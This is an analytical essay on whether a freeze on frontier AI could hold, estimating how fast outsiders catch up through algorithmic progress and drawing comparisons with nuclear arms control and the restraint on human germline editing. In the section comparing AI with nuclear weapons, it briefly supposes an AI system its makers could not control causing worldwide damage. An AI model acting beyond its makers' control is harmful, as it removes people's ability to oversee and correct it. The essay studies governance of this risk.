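An outsider with few chips can wait for training to become cheaper. Suppose that the leaders freeze at a level that took an amount of compute C to reach, and that an outsider can put C/R into a training run. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level by a factor of g each year, then after t years that level takes C/g^t. The outsider catches up when g^t equals R, which gives

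t = ln R / ln g.

The table shows t in years. Its second column gives the number of H100s that the outsider would need to run for 100 days if the frozen level took as much compute as Grok 4.

| Outsider's compute | H100s | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of the leader's | 5,800 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1/100 | 580 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 58 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

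Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 580 would cost about $18 million. Many companies and nearly all governments could afford that, if someone would sell them the chips. They would still need a data centre, training data and skilled staff.

The uncertainty about g affects the length of the lead more than a tenfold difference in chips does. An outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 2.1 years if g is 3, while one with a thousandth needs 1.7 years if g is 60.

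### Why estimates of g disagree

The rate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They used a formula in which a model's error in predicting text falls as its parameters and training data increase. They let each parameter and each unit of data count for more every year, and estimated the rate from models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4, and Gundlach and colleagues derived about 3 from falling prices.

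The rates of 16 and 60 come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median rate across levels was 16, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60. The paper forecasts a rate of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

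The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. Anson Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The MIRI figures also include post-training, which turns the pre-trained model into an assistant that can reason through problems. Developers improved post-training a great deal after 2023. Ho and colleagues also judged performance by errors in predicting text, while the MIRI figures use scores on capability tests.

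Test scores may exaggerate the gains. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* considers the estimate too high because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and the questions leak into training data. Newer models also use more compute to reason when they answer, which can make up for less training. The author accepts tuning and leaks as limitations but counts better reasoning as real progress. Some of the trend lines also start from wasteful early models such as Grok, which could inflate the estimate, but the author replies that capability levels without those models still show gains of 16 to 26 times a year.

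Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. The rate is uncertain, since relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten, but a sixfold yearly drop is a reasonable middle value. The higher estimates are more relevant to a freeze because they track how little compute followers need to repeat what a leader has already done. But all the estimates come from years in which the leaders were still working.

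A single comparison can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146 on Epoch's index with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Less than five months earlier, Grok 4 had scored 147 with more than a hundred times as much. No plausible value of g explains that difference. Epoch's compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Grok 4 probably used compute inefficiently, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with, by another speculative estimate, about an eighth as much. R should therefore reflect the compute a competent developer would need to reach the frozen level, which may be far less than the leader used.

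### What the sum leaves out

Outsiders learn partly from the developers that a freeze would stop. They read leaders' papers, hire their staff and train models on the output of leading models (distillation). British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking but still far behind the leading American models. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible explanation. A freeze would stop the flow of new methods, so g would fall. If it fell from 16 to 3, an outsider with a hundredth of the compute would need 4.2 years instead of 1.7. Outsiders could still copy the frozen models unless their owners withdrew them, so losing new methods would slow an outsider most after it had passed the frozen models' level.

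How far g would fall matters a great deal to MIRI's case for a halt. MIRI accepts that research outside a coalition might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but says this would take "many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state". If g is 20, as MIRI's own researcher expects, a hundredfold advantage lasts only a year and a half. For it to last ten years, g would have to fall to about 1.6. That is possible if the leaders' research stops and few outsiders have the skill to replace it, but nobody has measured how fast isolated developers improve.

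Growth in the outsider's own hardware shortens the lead. If its compute grows by a factor of h each year, the formula becomes t = ln R / (ln g + ln h). The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At g = 3, an outsider that kept up with this growth would close a hundredfold gap in 2.3 years, instead of 4.2 with constant compute. If the coalition cut off its supply and the outsider lost a fifth of its chips every year, it would need 5.3 years. Under these assumptions, control over new chips adds about three years to the lead. At g = 16 it adds only about half a year, because better methods then account for most of the outsider's progress.

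*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, which is close to Epoch's average lag of seven months. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the paper estimates that the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. The formula also gives two years for a hundredfold gap at g = 10.

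An outsider that caught up with the frozen frontier would still have to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further that is. If superintelligence took ten times as much compute as the frozen frontier, an outsider with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have to close a thousandfold gap, which would take 6.3 years at g = 3 and 1.7 years at g = 60.

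## How many states did nuclear restraint need?

In 1945 the United States had the kind of lead that a freeze on frontier AI would be meant to preserve. It alone could build an atomic bomb, and Americans disagreed about how long that would last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a 1944 memo in which Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science policymakers, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote as late as 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the scientists to come close. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

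Governments have since tried to restrain nuclear weapons through agreements of very different breadth.

| Agreement | Consent needed to start | Capable states outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | In practice, both great powers | Soviet Union, so it never started |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 named states | France, China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 named states and 40 others | India, Israel, Pakistan; France and China until 1992; North Korea since 2003 |
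| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | 7 exporting states | India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea; China until 2004 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | 9 of the 44 have not ratified |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Any 50 states | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### A plan for everyone

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and would license or inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its own bombs only at a late stage.

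The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that put disarmament first. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would set its own penalties for violations, and the veto would stay.

In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The plan had nearly universal support, but it had failed to win over the Soviet Union, the country whose bomb it most needed to prevent.

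Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. One cause was that the plan began with a survey of Soviet nuclear resources, and the United States could have walked away after seeing the results. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its secrecy about its progress and about its uranium and thorium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

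Inspection was a harder problem, because any scheme open enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed a great deal about Soviet defences, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil anyway. Neither government wanted the deal very much, either. American officials relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many of them expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb by August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

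A treaty between the two great powers alone would have met the same objections. The Baruch Plan's failure is therefore weak evidence against universal agreements, and better evidence that two powers struggle to agree while only one has the weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe think a symmetrical bargain might have been easier to find if the two had been equally strong in both conventional and nuclear arms. They also warn against relying on the outcome of a single case.

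### Three states and a partial ban

By the early 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing nuclear weapons, and fallout was spreading around the world. The three countries first tried to ban all tests but could not agree on how to detect underground explosions. In 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them without sending inspectors. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect that October, as soon as the three had ratified it, and now has 126 parties.

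France and China did not join the treaty. China tested its first bomb a year after the treaty took effect and exploded 23 devices in the atmosphere, the last in 1980. France tested in the atmosphere over the Pacific until 1974, when it moved its tests underground in response to pressure from countries in the region, including a case Australia and New Zealand had brought before the International Court of Justice.

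Even so, the treaty stopped most of the fallout. Its three founders had carried out more than 400 atmospheric tests before it took effect and carried out none afterwards, while France and China together added about 70. The French and Chinese tests did harm, but they didn't cancel the benefit of other countries' restraint, because each test avoided meant less fallout worldwide, including less of the strontium that built up in children's teeth.

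The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The founders moved their tests underground, and about three quarters of all nuclear tests to date have been underground. The three states could agree quickly in part because the treaty let them keep developing weapons.

### A treaty against the spread of the bomb

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) had a more ambitious aim. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the states that already had nuclear weapons promised to pursue disarmament. To take effect, the treaty needed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states to ratify it, a rule known as a minimum participation clause. It took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

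The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France and China had both tested by then, so they could join as recognised nuclear powers in 1992 and keep their arsenals. India first tested in 1974 and could have joined only by giving up its weapons. Pakistan and Israel were in a similar position once they had nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

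NPT membership therefore meant different things for different states. Most parties had no prospect of building a bomb, and five had nuclear weapons and kept them. The treaty mattered mainly for the few dozen others that could have built weapons and had reasons to consider it.

### Why most of them complied

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains the treaty as collusion between the superpowers. In their theory, the superpowers must coerce some states to achieve widespread restraint, but this is practical only if most of the others comply willingly. Suppose 35 states could build a bomb and the superpowers can coerce only five. The other 30 must hold back voluntarily, and many of them will do so only if they expect someone to stop their rivals.

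Each superpower also needed the other to take part. If the United States had restrained its allies while the Soviet Union armed its own, it would have taken on the burden of a policy that helped its enemy. By colluding, the superpowers shared the burden and removed that danger. Coe and Vaynman trace the motive to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation, which had disrupted their alliances and which they had partly caused. According to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), both had begun sharing nuclear technology in the 1950s with allies such as France and China. They then worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so that nuclear assistance would come with safeguards.

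The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes part of this account in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017). He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb, and to the fact that the superpowers could by then destroy each other, which forced them to stabilise their rivalry. Both explanations hold that two governments did most of the enforcing, but they differ on why those two could cooperate. If Nuti is right, the superpowers could collude in 1968 because they had reached the rough equality that was missing in 1946.

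Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* treats proliferation as many prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals, each afraid that its neighbour will arm first. A superpower can change those calculations one country at a time, and the two superpowers used both bribes and threats to get some of their clients to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Security guarantees were the most valuable reward. An ally that trusts the United States to defend it has less need for its own bomb. But Hal Brands, another historian in the forum, wonders how much of the effect came from the promise and how much from the American troops who made it believable in places such as West Germany and South Korea. Either way, a treaty organisation with 191 members could not have offered the protection that the United States did.

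The same dependence on a few governments made enforcement uneven. When Israel, South Africa and Pakistan went ahead with nuclear weapons, American officials settled for persuading them to conceal the weapons and not to test them. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of Pakistan's programme that the United States still objected but would "set that aside for the time being". Nuti argues more broadly that both Washington and Moscow put strategy before non-proliferation whenever the two conflicted.

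### Suppliers and inspectors

A country that wants a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and few countries could make either without foreign help. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that how fast nuclear weapons spread depends heavily on competition between suppliers. Buyers can play competing suppliers off against each other, but fewer countries can get what they need when suppliers form a cartel.

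India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. France was not yet a party to the NPT, but because it sold nuclear technology, its participation mattered more than that of a hundred states that sold none. The seven governments thus gained influence over nearly every other country's prospects of acquiring nuclear technology.

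A cartel of this kind weakens when a holdout becomes a supplier. Pakistan was outside the group, and Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped build its bomb, ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Gheorghe expects suppliers to find cooperation harder if competition between great powers intensifies.

According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the IAEA can inspect nuclear facilities and report violations, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. The council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. So even if nearly every state accepts inspections, punishing violations still depends on agreement among a handful of states.

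Iran shows what this system can and cannot do. An Iranian opposition group, rather than the IAEA, exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in a deal with six powers. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it then began to exceed them. The other five powers stayed in the deal, but they could not make up for the loss of the United States, whose sanctions mattered most.

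### Forty-four signatures, or none that count

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, including those underground. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. All 44 had nuclear reactors when they helped negotiate the treaty, and 35 have ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it. Russia, also a signatory, withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

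Even if each of the 44 states had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is only about 10%. After thirty years, 179 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force.

Yet testing has nearly stopped. France and China carried out their last acknowledged tests in 1996, and India and Pakistan carried out theirs in 1998. Since then only North Korea has openly tested a weapon, six times between 2006 and 2017. A worldwide monitoring system for the treaty already operates provisionally. The nuclear powers have refrained from testing under moratoriums that each declared for itself, without the legal guarantee they once thought essential.

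Their restraint required fairly little sacrifice, however. The five recognised powers had carried out about 2,000 tests by 1996 and could maintain their arsenals with what they had learned. Their compliance is also disputed. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States accused China, at a conference in spring 2026, of carrying out a prohibited test in 2020. China said that it honours its moratorium. Without the treaty in force, neither side can demand the on-site inspection that might settle the matter.

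The supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did not wait for the nuclear powers to join. It took effect in 2021, after 50 states had ratified it, and now has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. One is South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them. The treaty therefore binds some states that could build weapons, though those states had already renounced them under the NPT. Supporters hope the treaty will stigmatise the bomb over time, but so far no nuclear-armed state has reduced its arsenal because of it.

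### The core in 2026

The two largest nuclear powers also limited their own arsenals, in treaties with each other. Under START I, which took effect in 1994, each side could inspect the other's forces, and inspectors monitored certain missile factories around the clock. Two parties were enough because no other arsenal was close to as large.

The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia had already halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both sides said they would keep to the warhead limits. At the conference in spring 2026, Russia and China regretted that the United States had not negotiated a successor and urged it to consider a Russian offer to respect the old limits for another year.

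The United States wants nuclear arms talks to include China, which now has an estimated 620 warheads. China refuses, calling this an attempt to shift responsibility from the country with the largest arsenal. A limit that needed two signatures in the 1990s may now need three, because China's arsenal has grown. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race that would damage non-proliferation, which superpower cooperation has historically supported.

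The NPT's eleventh review conference, held that spring, ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The main obstacle was a sentence, which the United States insisted on, saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the draft forward because he saw no consensus.

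It was the third review in a row to fail. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and the United States had blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East. Because the reviews work by consensus, one or two states can stop all the others from reaching an agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes the latest failure as a sign of a system under strain.

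The failure did not release anyone from the treaty, and many governments at the conference repeated their support for it. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that rhetorical support is still strong but follow-through is weak. The five recognised nuclear powers could not agree on how to deal with Iran or with each other, but they worked together to protect their own position by removing specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

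### Success by a few, or failure because of a few?

In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten countries, including South Africa, built weapons, so on that count 21 to 28 stopped before building any.

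Maas thinks people underestimate how common such restraint is, because they remember new bombs and broken treaties better than weapons that nobody built. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked. He acknowledges, though, that governments gave up dangerous technologies for many reasons, including cost and bureaucratic infighting. Real concern about the risks or their treaty commitments was the reason in only a few cases, so an abandoned programme is not necessarily a success for the NPT.

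Those who credit a core of powers with nuclear restraint can point to the slower spread of nuclear weapons since the NPT took effect. Six countries acquired them in the 25 years before the treaty, counting Israel, which most historians place in that period. Four have done so in the 56 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The rate fell from about one every four years to one every fourteen. In contrast to earlier studies, Coe and Vaynman conclude from their theory that the nonproliferation regime substantially reduced proliferation. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, credit American pressure on both allies and adversaries with helping to keep proliferation slow, but they think this pressure is losing its effect.

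The core may not have caused the change of pace, because the richest and most determined countries would probably have built their bombs first anyway, leaving a slower group behind. Some critics think the regime made matters worse. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) cites their argument that sharing civilian nuclear technology led some countries to start weapons programmes they otherwise would not have.

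On the opposing reading, the regime failed where it was most needed. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had dangerous neighbours or enemies and strong reasons to want a bomb, and all four got one. The states that complied often had less at stake or a powerful protector. Many of them also resent that the regime lets five countries keep weapons it forbids to everyone else, and that resentment makes the bargain harder to maintain as disarmament stalls.

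The evidence supports the first reading if the aim was to keep the number of nuclear states low, and the second if the aim was to prevent any new ones. Two superpowers, a few exporters and a widely accepted inspectorate could greatly slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but they could not stop a determined state that was willing to accept the consequences, and they sometimes chose not to try. The nuclear record suggests that a small core can be enough when some failures are acceptable.

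### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A few failures were tolerable because the world can survive one more nuclear state. Pakistan's bomb made South Asia more dangerous, but a new nuclear state has strong reasons not to use its weapons, since its enemies could retaliate. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But an AI system that its makers could not control might do damage whatever they intended, and retaliating against them would come too late to prevent it.

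About seven in ten of the states in Maas's count stopped short of a bomb. That rate would be far too low for AI if a single advanced system could cause a worldwide disaster. If three AI developers each held back with that probability, independently, all three would do so only about a third of the time.

Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons bring much less strategic value once a country can strike back after any attack. The superpowers could therefore safely stop at that level. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI, where a more capable system may always be worth having.

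The NPT mostly restrained countries that did not yet have the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union asked other countries not to build nuclear weapons while they kept building their own. Trager concludes that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful", and suggests letting a few actors hold a dangerous technology in return for policing it. That arrangement could limit the spread of AI to new developers. A halt would require the leading powers themselves to stop, which is closer to what the Baruch Plan would have required than to what the NPT achieved.

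AI is also harder to track than nuclear material. Enriching uranium takes a large plant and leaves physical traces, whereas software can be copied in minutes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists this difficulty among their most common reservations. Several of the works propose controlling advanced chips instead, as the closest equivalent to fissile material. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does nothing about open-weight models already published. Mauricio Baker, in one of the 43 works, is more hopeful. He argues that inspectors could make the problem no harder than those nuclear treaties have already handled, if they focus on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

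The danger of nuclear weapons was easier to agree on than the danger of advanced AI. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, while experts still dispute whether advanced AI could cause a comparable disaster. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The greatest difference may be commercial. In the 1940s governments owned the nuclear programmes, and nobody knew whether atomic energy would be profitable. Private companies lead AI development, and their products already earn money in many industries. Trager observes that the bans on biological and chemical weapons were easier to reach because some powerful countries thought other weapons worked better. Few governments see a better alternative to AI. The NPT could also offer countries civilian reactors in exchange for giving up the bomb, because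 uranium for most power plants needs much less enrichment than uranium for weapons. With general-purpose AI, the system a government wants for its economy may be the same one the agreement is meant to prevent.

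## How has germline editing been held back without a global treaty?

No worldwide treaty forbids germline editing, no inspectors look for violations, and no great power enforces restraint. Yet the only children known to have been born from edited embryos are three from one experiment in China that became public in 2018. Germline editing is the best evidence that countries can choose not to use a valuable technology without first negotiating an agreement.

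### What countries have held back from

Doctors already edit DNA in patients' blood and other body cells to treat illnesses such as sickle cell disease, and patients don't pass those changes to their children. Germline edits are inherited, so they could rid a family of a hereditary disease. But the standard tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this has caused large unintended changes and possibly the loss of whole chromosomes, as Hunt reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026). An edit can miss its target or reach only some of the embryo's cells. Many people also fear that parents would move from preventing disease to choosing their children's height or intelligence.

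Many bans on germline modification are older than CRISPR. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* describes a survey in which thirteen of fourteen countries prohibited it, even though all fourteen were fairly permissive and allowed research on embryonic stem cells. The one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, forbids interventions meant to change the DNA of a person's descendants. About thirty European states have ratified it, but the United States, China, Britain and Germany have not, so it leaves out many of the countries able to edit embryos.

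Chinese researchers first edited a human embryo in a laboratory dish in 2015. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) reported that this caused a global outcry and pleas from scientists not to make a baby. In December 2015, the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), said it would be irresponsible to use the technique in patients until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" for the proposed use. The organisers left regulation to each country but asked all of them to work towards common norms. Also in 2015, the US Congress blocked pregnancies from edited embryos.

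### An experiment that sixty outsiders knew or suspected

In June 2016 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, secretly began organising a team to edit embryos and use them to start pregnancies, which China had banned. *Making sense of it all* quotes the findings of the official investigation. He Jiankui forged ethics papers and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, aiming to give their children resistance to the virus. People with HIV could not legally have fertility treatment, so his team sent other people to take the blood tests. Two women became pregnant and had three babies, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019).

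The experiment became public on 25 November 2018, 29 months after it began. The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2019) reports that Antonio Regalado, a journalist, had learned of it from a Chinese registry of clinical trials. Regalado could find the trial only because the researchers had applied to register it. The registry had rejected the application on 8 November, according to Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*. In a video that Cheng (2019) quotes, He Jiankui said that twin girls had been born "a few weeks ago".

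China's health commission and He Jiankui's university said they had known nothing about his experiment. But *The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a publicist hired by He Jiankui listed five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing. One was Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, who learned of a pregnancy and objected to the experiment. Mello did not report it and stayed on as an adviser to He Jiankui's company, according to *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019).

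If each of those sixty people had independently had a 2% chance of alerting the authorities, there would have been a 70% chance that at least one of them did. No warning stopped the experiment. Either they were even less willing to speak up, or they all kept quiet for similar reasons, such as a promise of confidentiality or uncertainty about whom to tell. An AI agreement that relied on insiders to expose violations could fail in the same way.

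China took less time to punish He Jiankui than to detect his work. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received lesser sentences. The charge was practising medicine illegally, as China did not add implanting edited embryos to its criminal code until 2021.

### A moratorium that critics thought unnecessary

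The news broke just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned the experiment but did not rule out later uses of the technology. The organisers said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

In March 2019 Eric Lander, head of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, and 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on germline editing. Governments would voluntarily pledge not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, took part in an international assessment and had broad support at home. "You can enforce by international opprobrium," Lander said (Cohen 2019, *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*).

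Some critics thought the proposed moratorium went too far. David Baltimore, who had chaired both summits, agreed that the technique was unsafe but saw no need for a moratorium. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist in London, said that national laws already amounted to a global ban. BioSpace's *Leading Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing* reports that George Daley, dean of Harvard Medical School, asked who would decide when to lift the moratorium. Others thought the proposal was too weak. In *One Week Later*, the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, called a moratorium the minimum and asked for a legally binding prohibition.

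A pledge between governments could restrain legal use of germline editing even if it did nothing about rogue scientists. The proposed moratorium was mainly about what governments would approve, and a government cannot license a new clinic in secret for long. Sarah Norcross, who runs a British genetics charity, doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He Jiankui, since he had acted in secret and against a clear scientific consensus (quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*). She is probably right about him.

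Governments did not adopt the moratorium, and expert bodies kept writing conditions for future use. In the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), an international commission set out a route to limited approval but insisted that national and international oversight come first. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a governance framework that proposed trial registries, confidential reporting of malpractice and a review after three years. No review had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, which calls the current rules "fragmented, largely voluntary".

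The *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (Royal Society, 2023) concluded that germline editing "remains unacceptable at this time" and did not repeat the call for a pathway to trials. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year international moratorium, twice as long as Lander's group had suggested.

### Seventy-five prohibitions and no permission

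Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) give the fullest count of national rules in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. Of the 106 countries they examined, 96 had relevant laws, guidelines or other policy documents. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* gives the breakdown. Laboratory research here means editing embryos, eggs or sperm without starting a pregnancy.

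| Policy | To make a baby | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Expressly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| No rule or no clear position | 31 | 72 |

Countries agree much more strongly on prohibiting gene-edited babies than on restricting the research that would make them possible. Where that research is permitted, more people can learn how to make gene-edited babies even while every prohibition stays in place. A clinic might also try to open in one of the 31 countries without a clear rule, or in one of the roughly 90 that the survey did not examine.

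The Center for Genetics and Society, two of whose staff helped write the survey, concludes that a global agreement could be within reach. In *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (2019), Rosemann, Balen and colleagues see important differences in values around the world and a "complicated and diverse regulatory landscape". Both can be right, because countries with different values can all reject a procedure that is still unsafe. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) similarly argues that all nations agree germline editing should not proceed for now, but will probably diverge if it proves safe and effective.

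South Africa may be an early case of a country permitting germline editing. Its 2024 research ethics guidelines listed conditions for such editing, which some bioethicists read as permission. Others think an existing health law still forbids it.

### Why the rules converged

Governments were hearing much the same advice. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reviews statements from professional and ethics bodies, most of them in Europe and the United States but some in China, Japan and Latin America. Most of the statements expressly opposed germline editing for the time being. This advice was easy to follow because there was no industry to close and no voters would lose a treatment they already had.

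Scientists also had their own reasons to police each other. Researchers depend on grants, journals and university posts, and can lose all three. Williams reports in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* that Rice University in Texas conducted an ethics investigation of Michael Deem, an American scientist linked to the experiment, who has since left the university. In 2019, a WHO panel proposed that funders and journal editors enforce a registry of gene-editing experiments. Researchers who treat patients with CRISPR also had reason to protect their own field. Wei Wensheng, a Chinese biologist who signed the call for a moratorium, worried that the scandal would overshadow legitimate gene therapy.

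CRISPR is cheap and easy to use, but producing a gene-edited baby also requires a fertility clinic and people who can handle embryos. He Jiankui had to recruit both. Clinics usually work under licence, so regulators can punish those that take part. Demand was also weak, although The Scientist reported that fertility clinics had sought He Jiankui's advice.

All these pressures worked against germline editing, so it is hard to say how much the professional norms achieved on their own. The norms would have faced a much harder test if clinics had been turning away thousands of paying customers.

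### Does this show coordination without agreement?

Grace counts germline editing as a case of restraint even though she thinks it would make countries more competitive. She says social pressure, as well as self-interest and stigma, can make behaviour converge. People may condemn others because they fear being condemned for staying silent, so a few committed people can sustain a norm that most would not defend unprompted.

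That pressure was not working in 2018, when dozens of people kept quiet about a pregnancy. Grace's description of the restraint as "without explicit coordination" needs qualifying, given the summits and the Oviedo Convention. But no country appears to have made its ban depend on another country's. China, for example, did not offer to forbid edited babies if the United States would do the same. Governments behaved like the players in Grace's simple game who need no treaty because they do not want to build, regardless of what the other side does.

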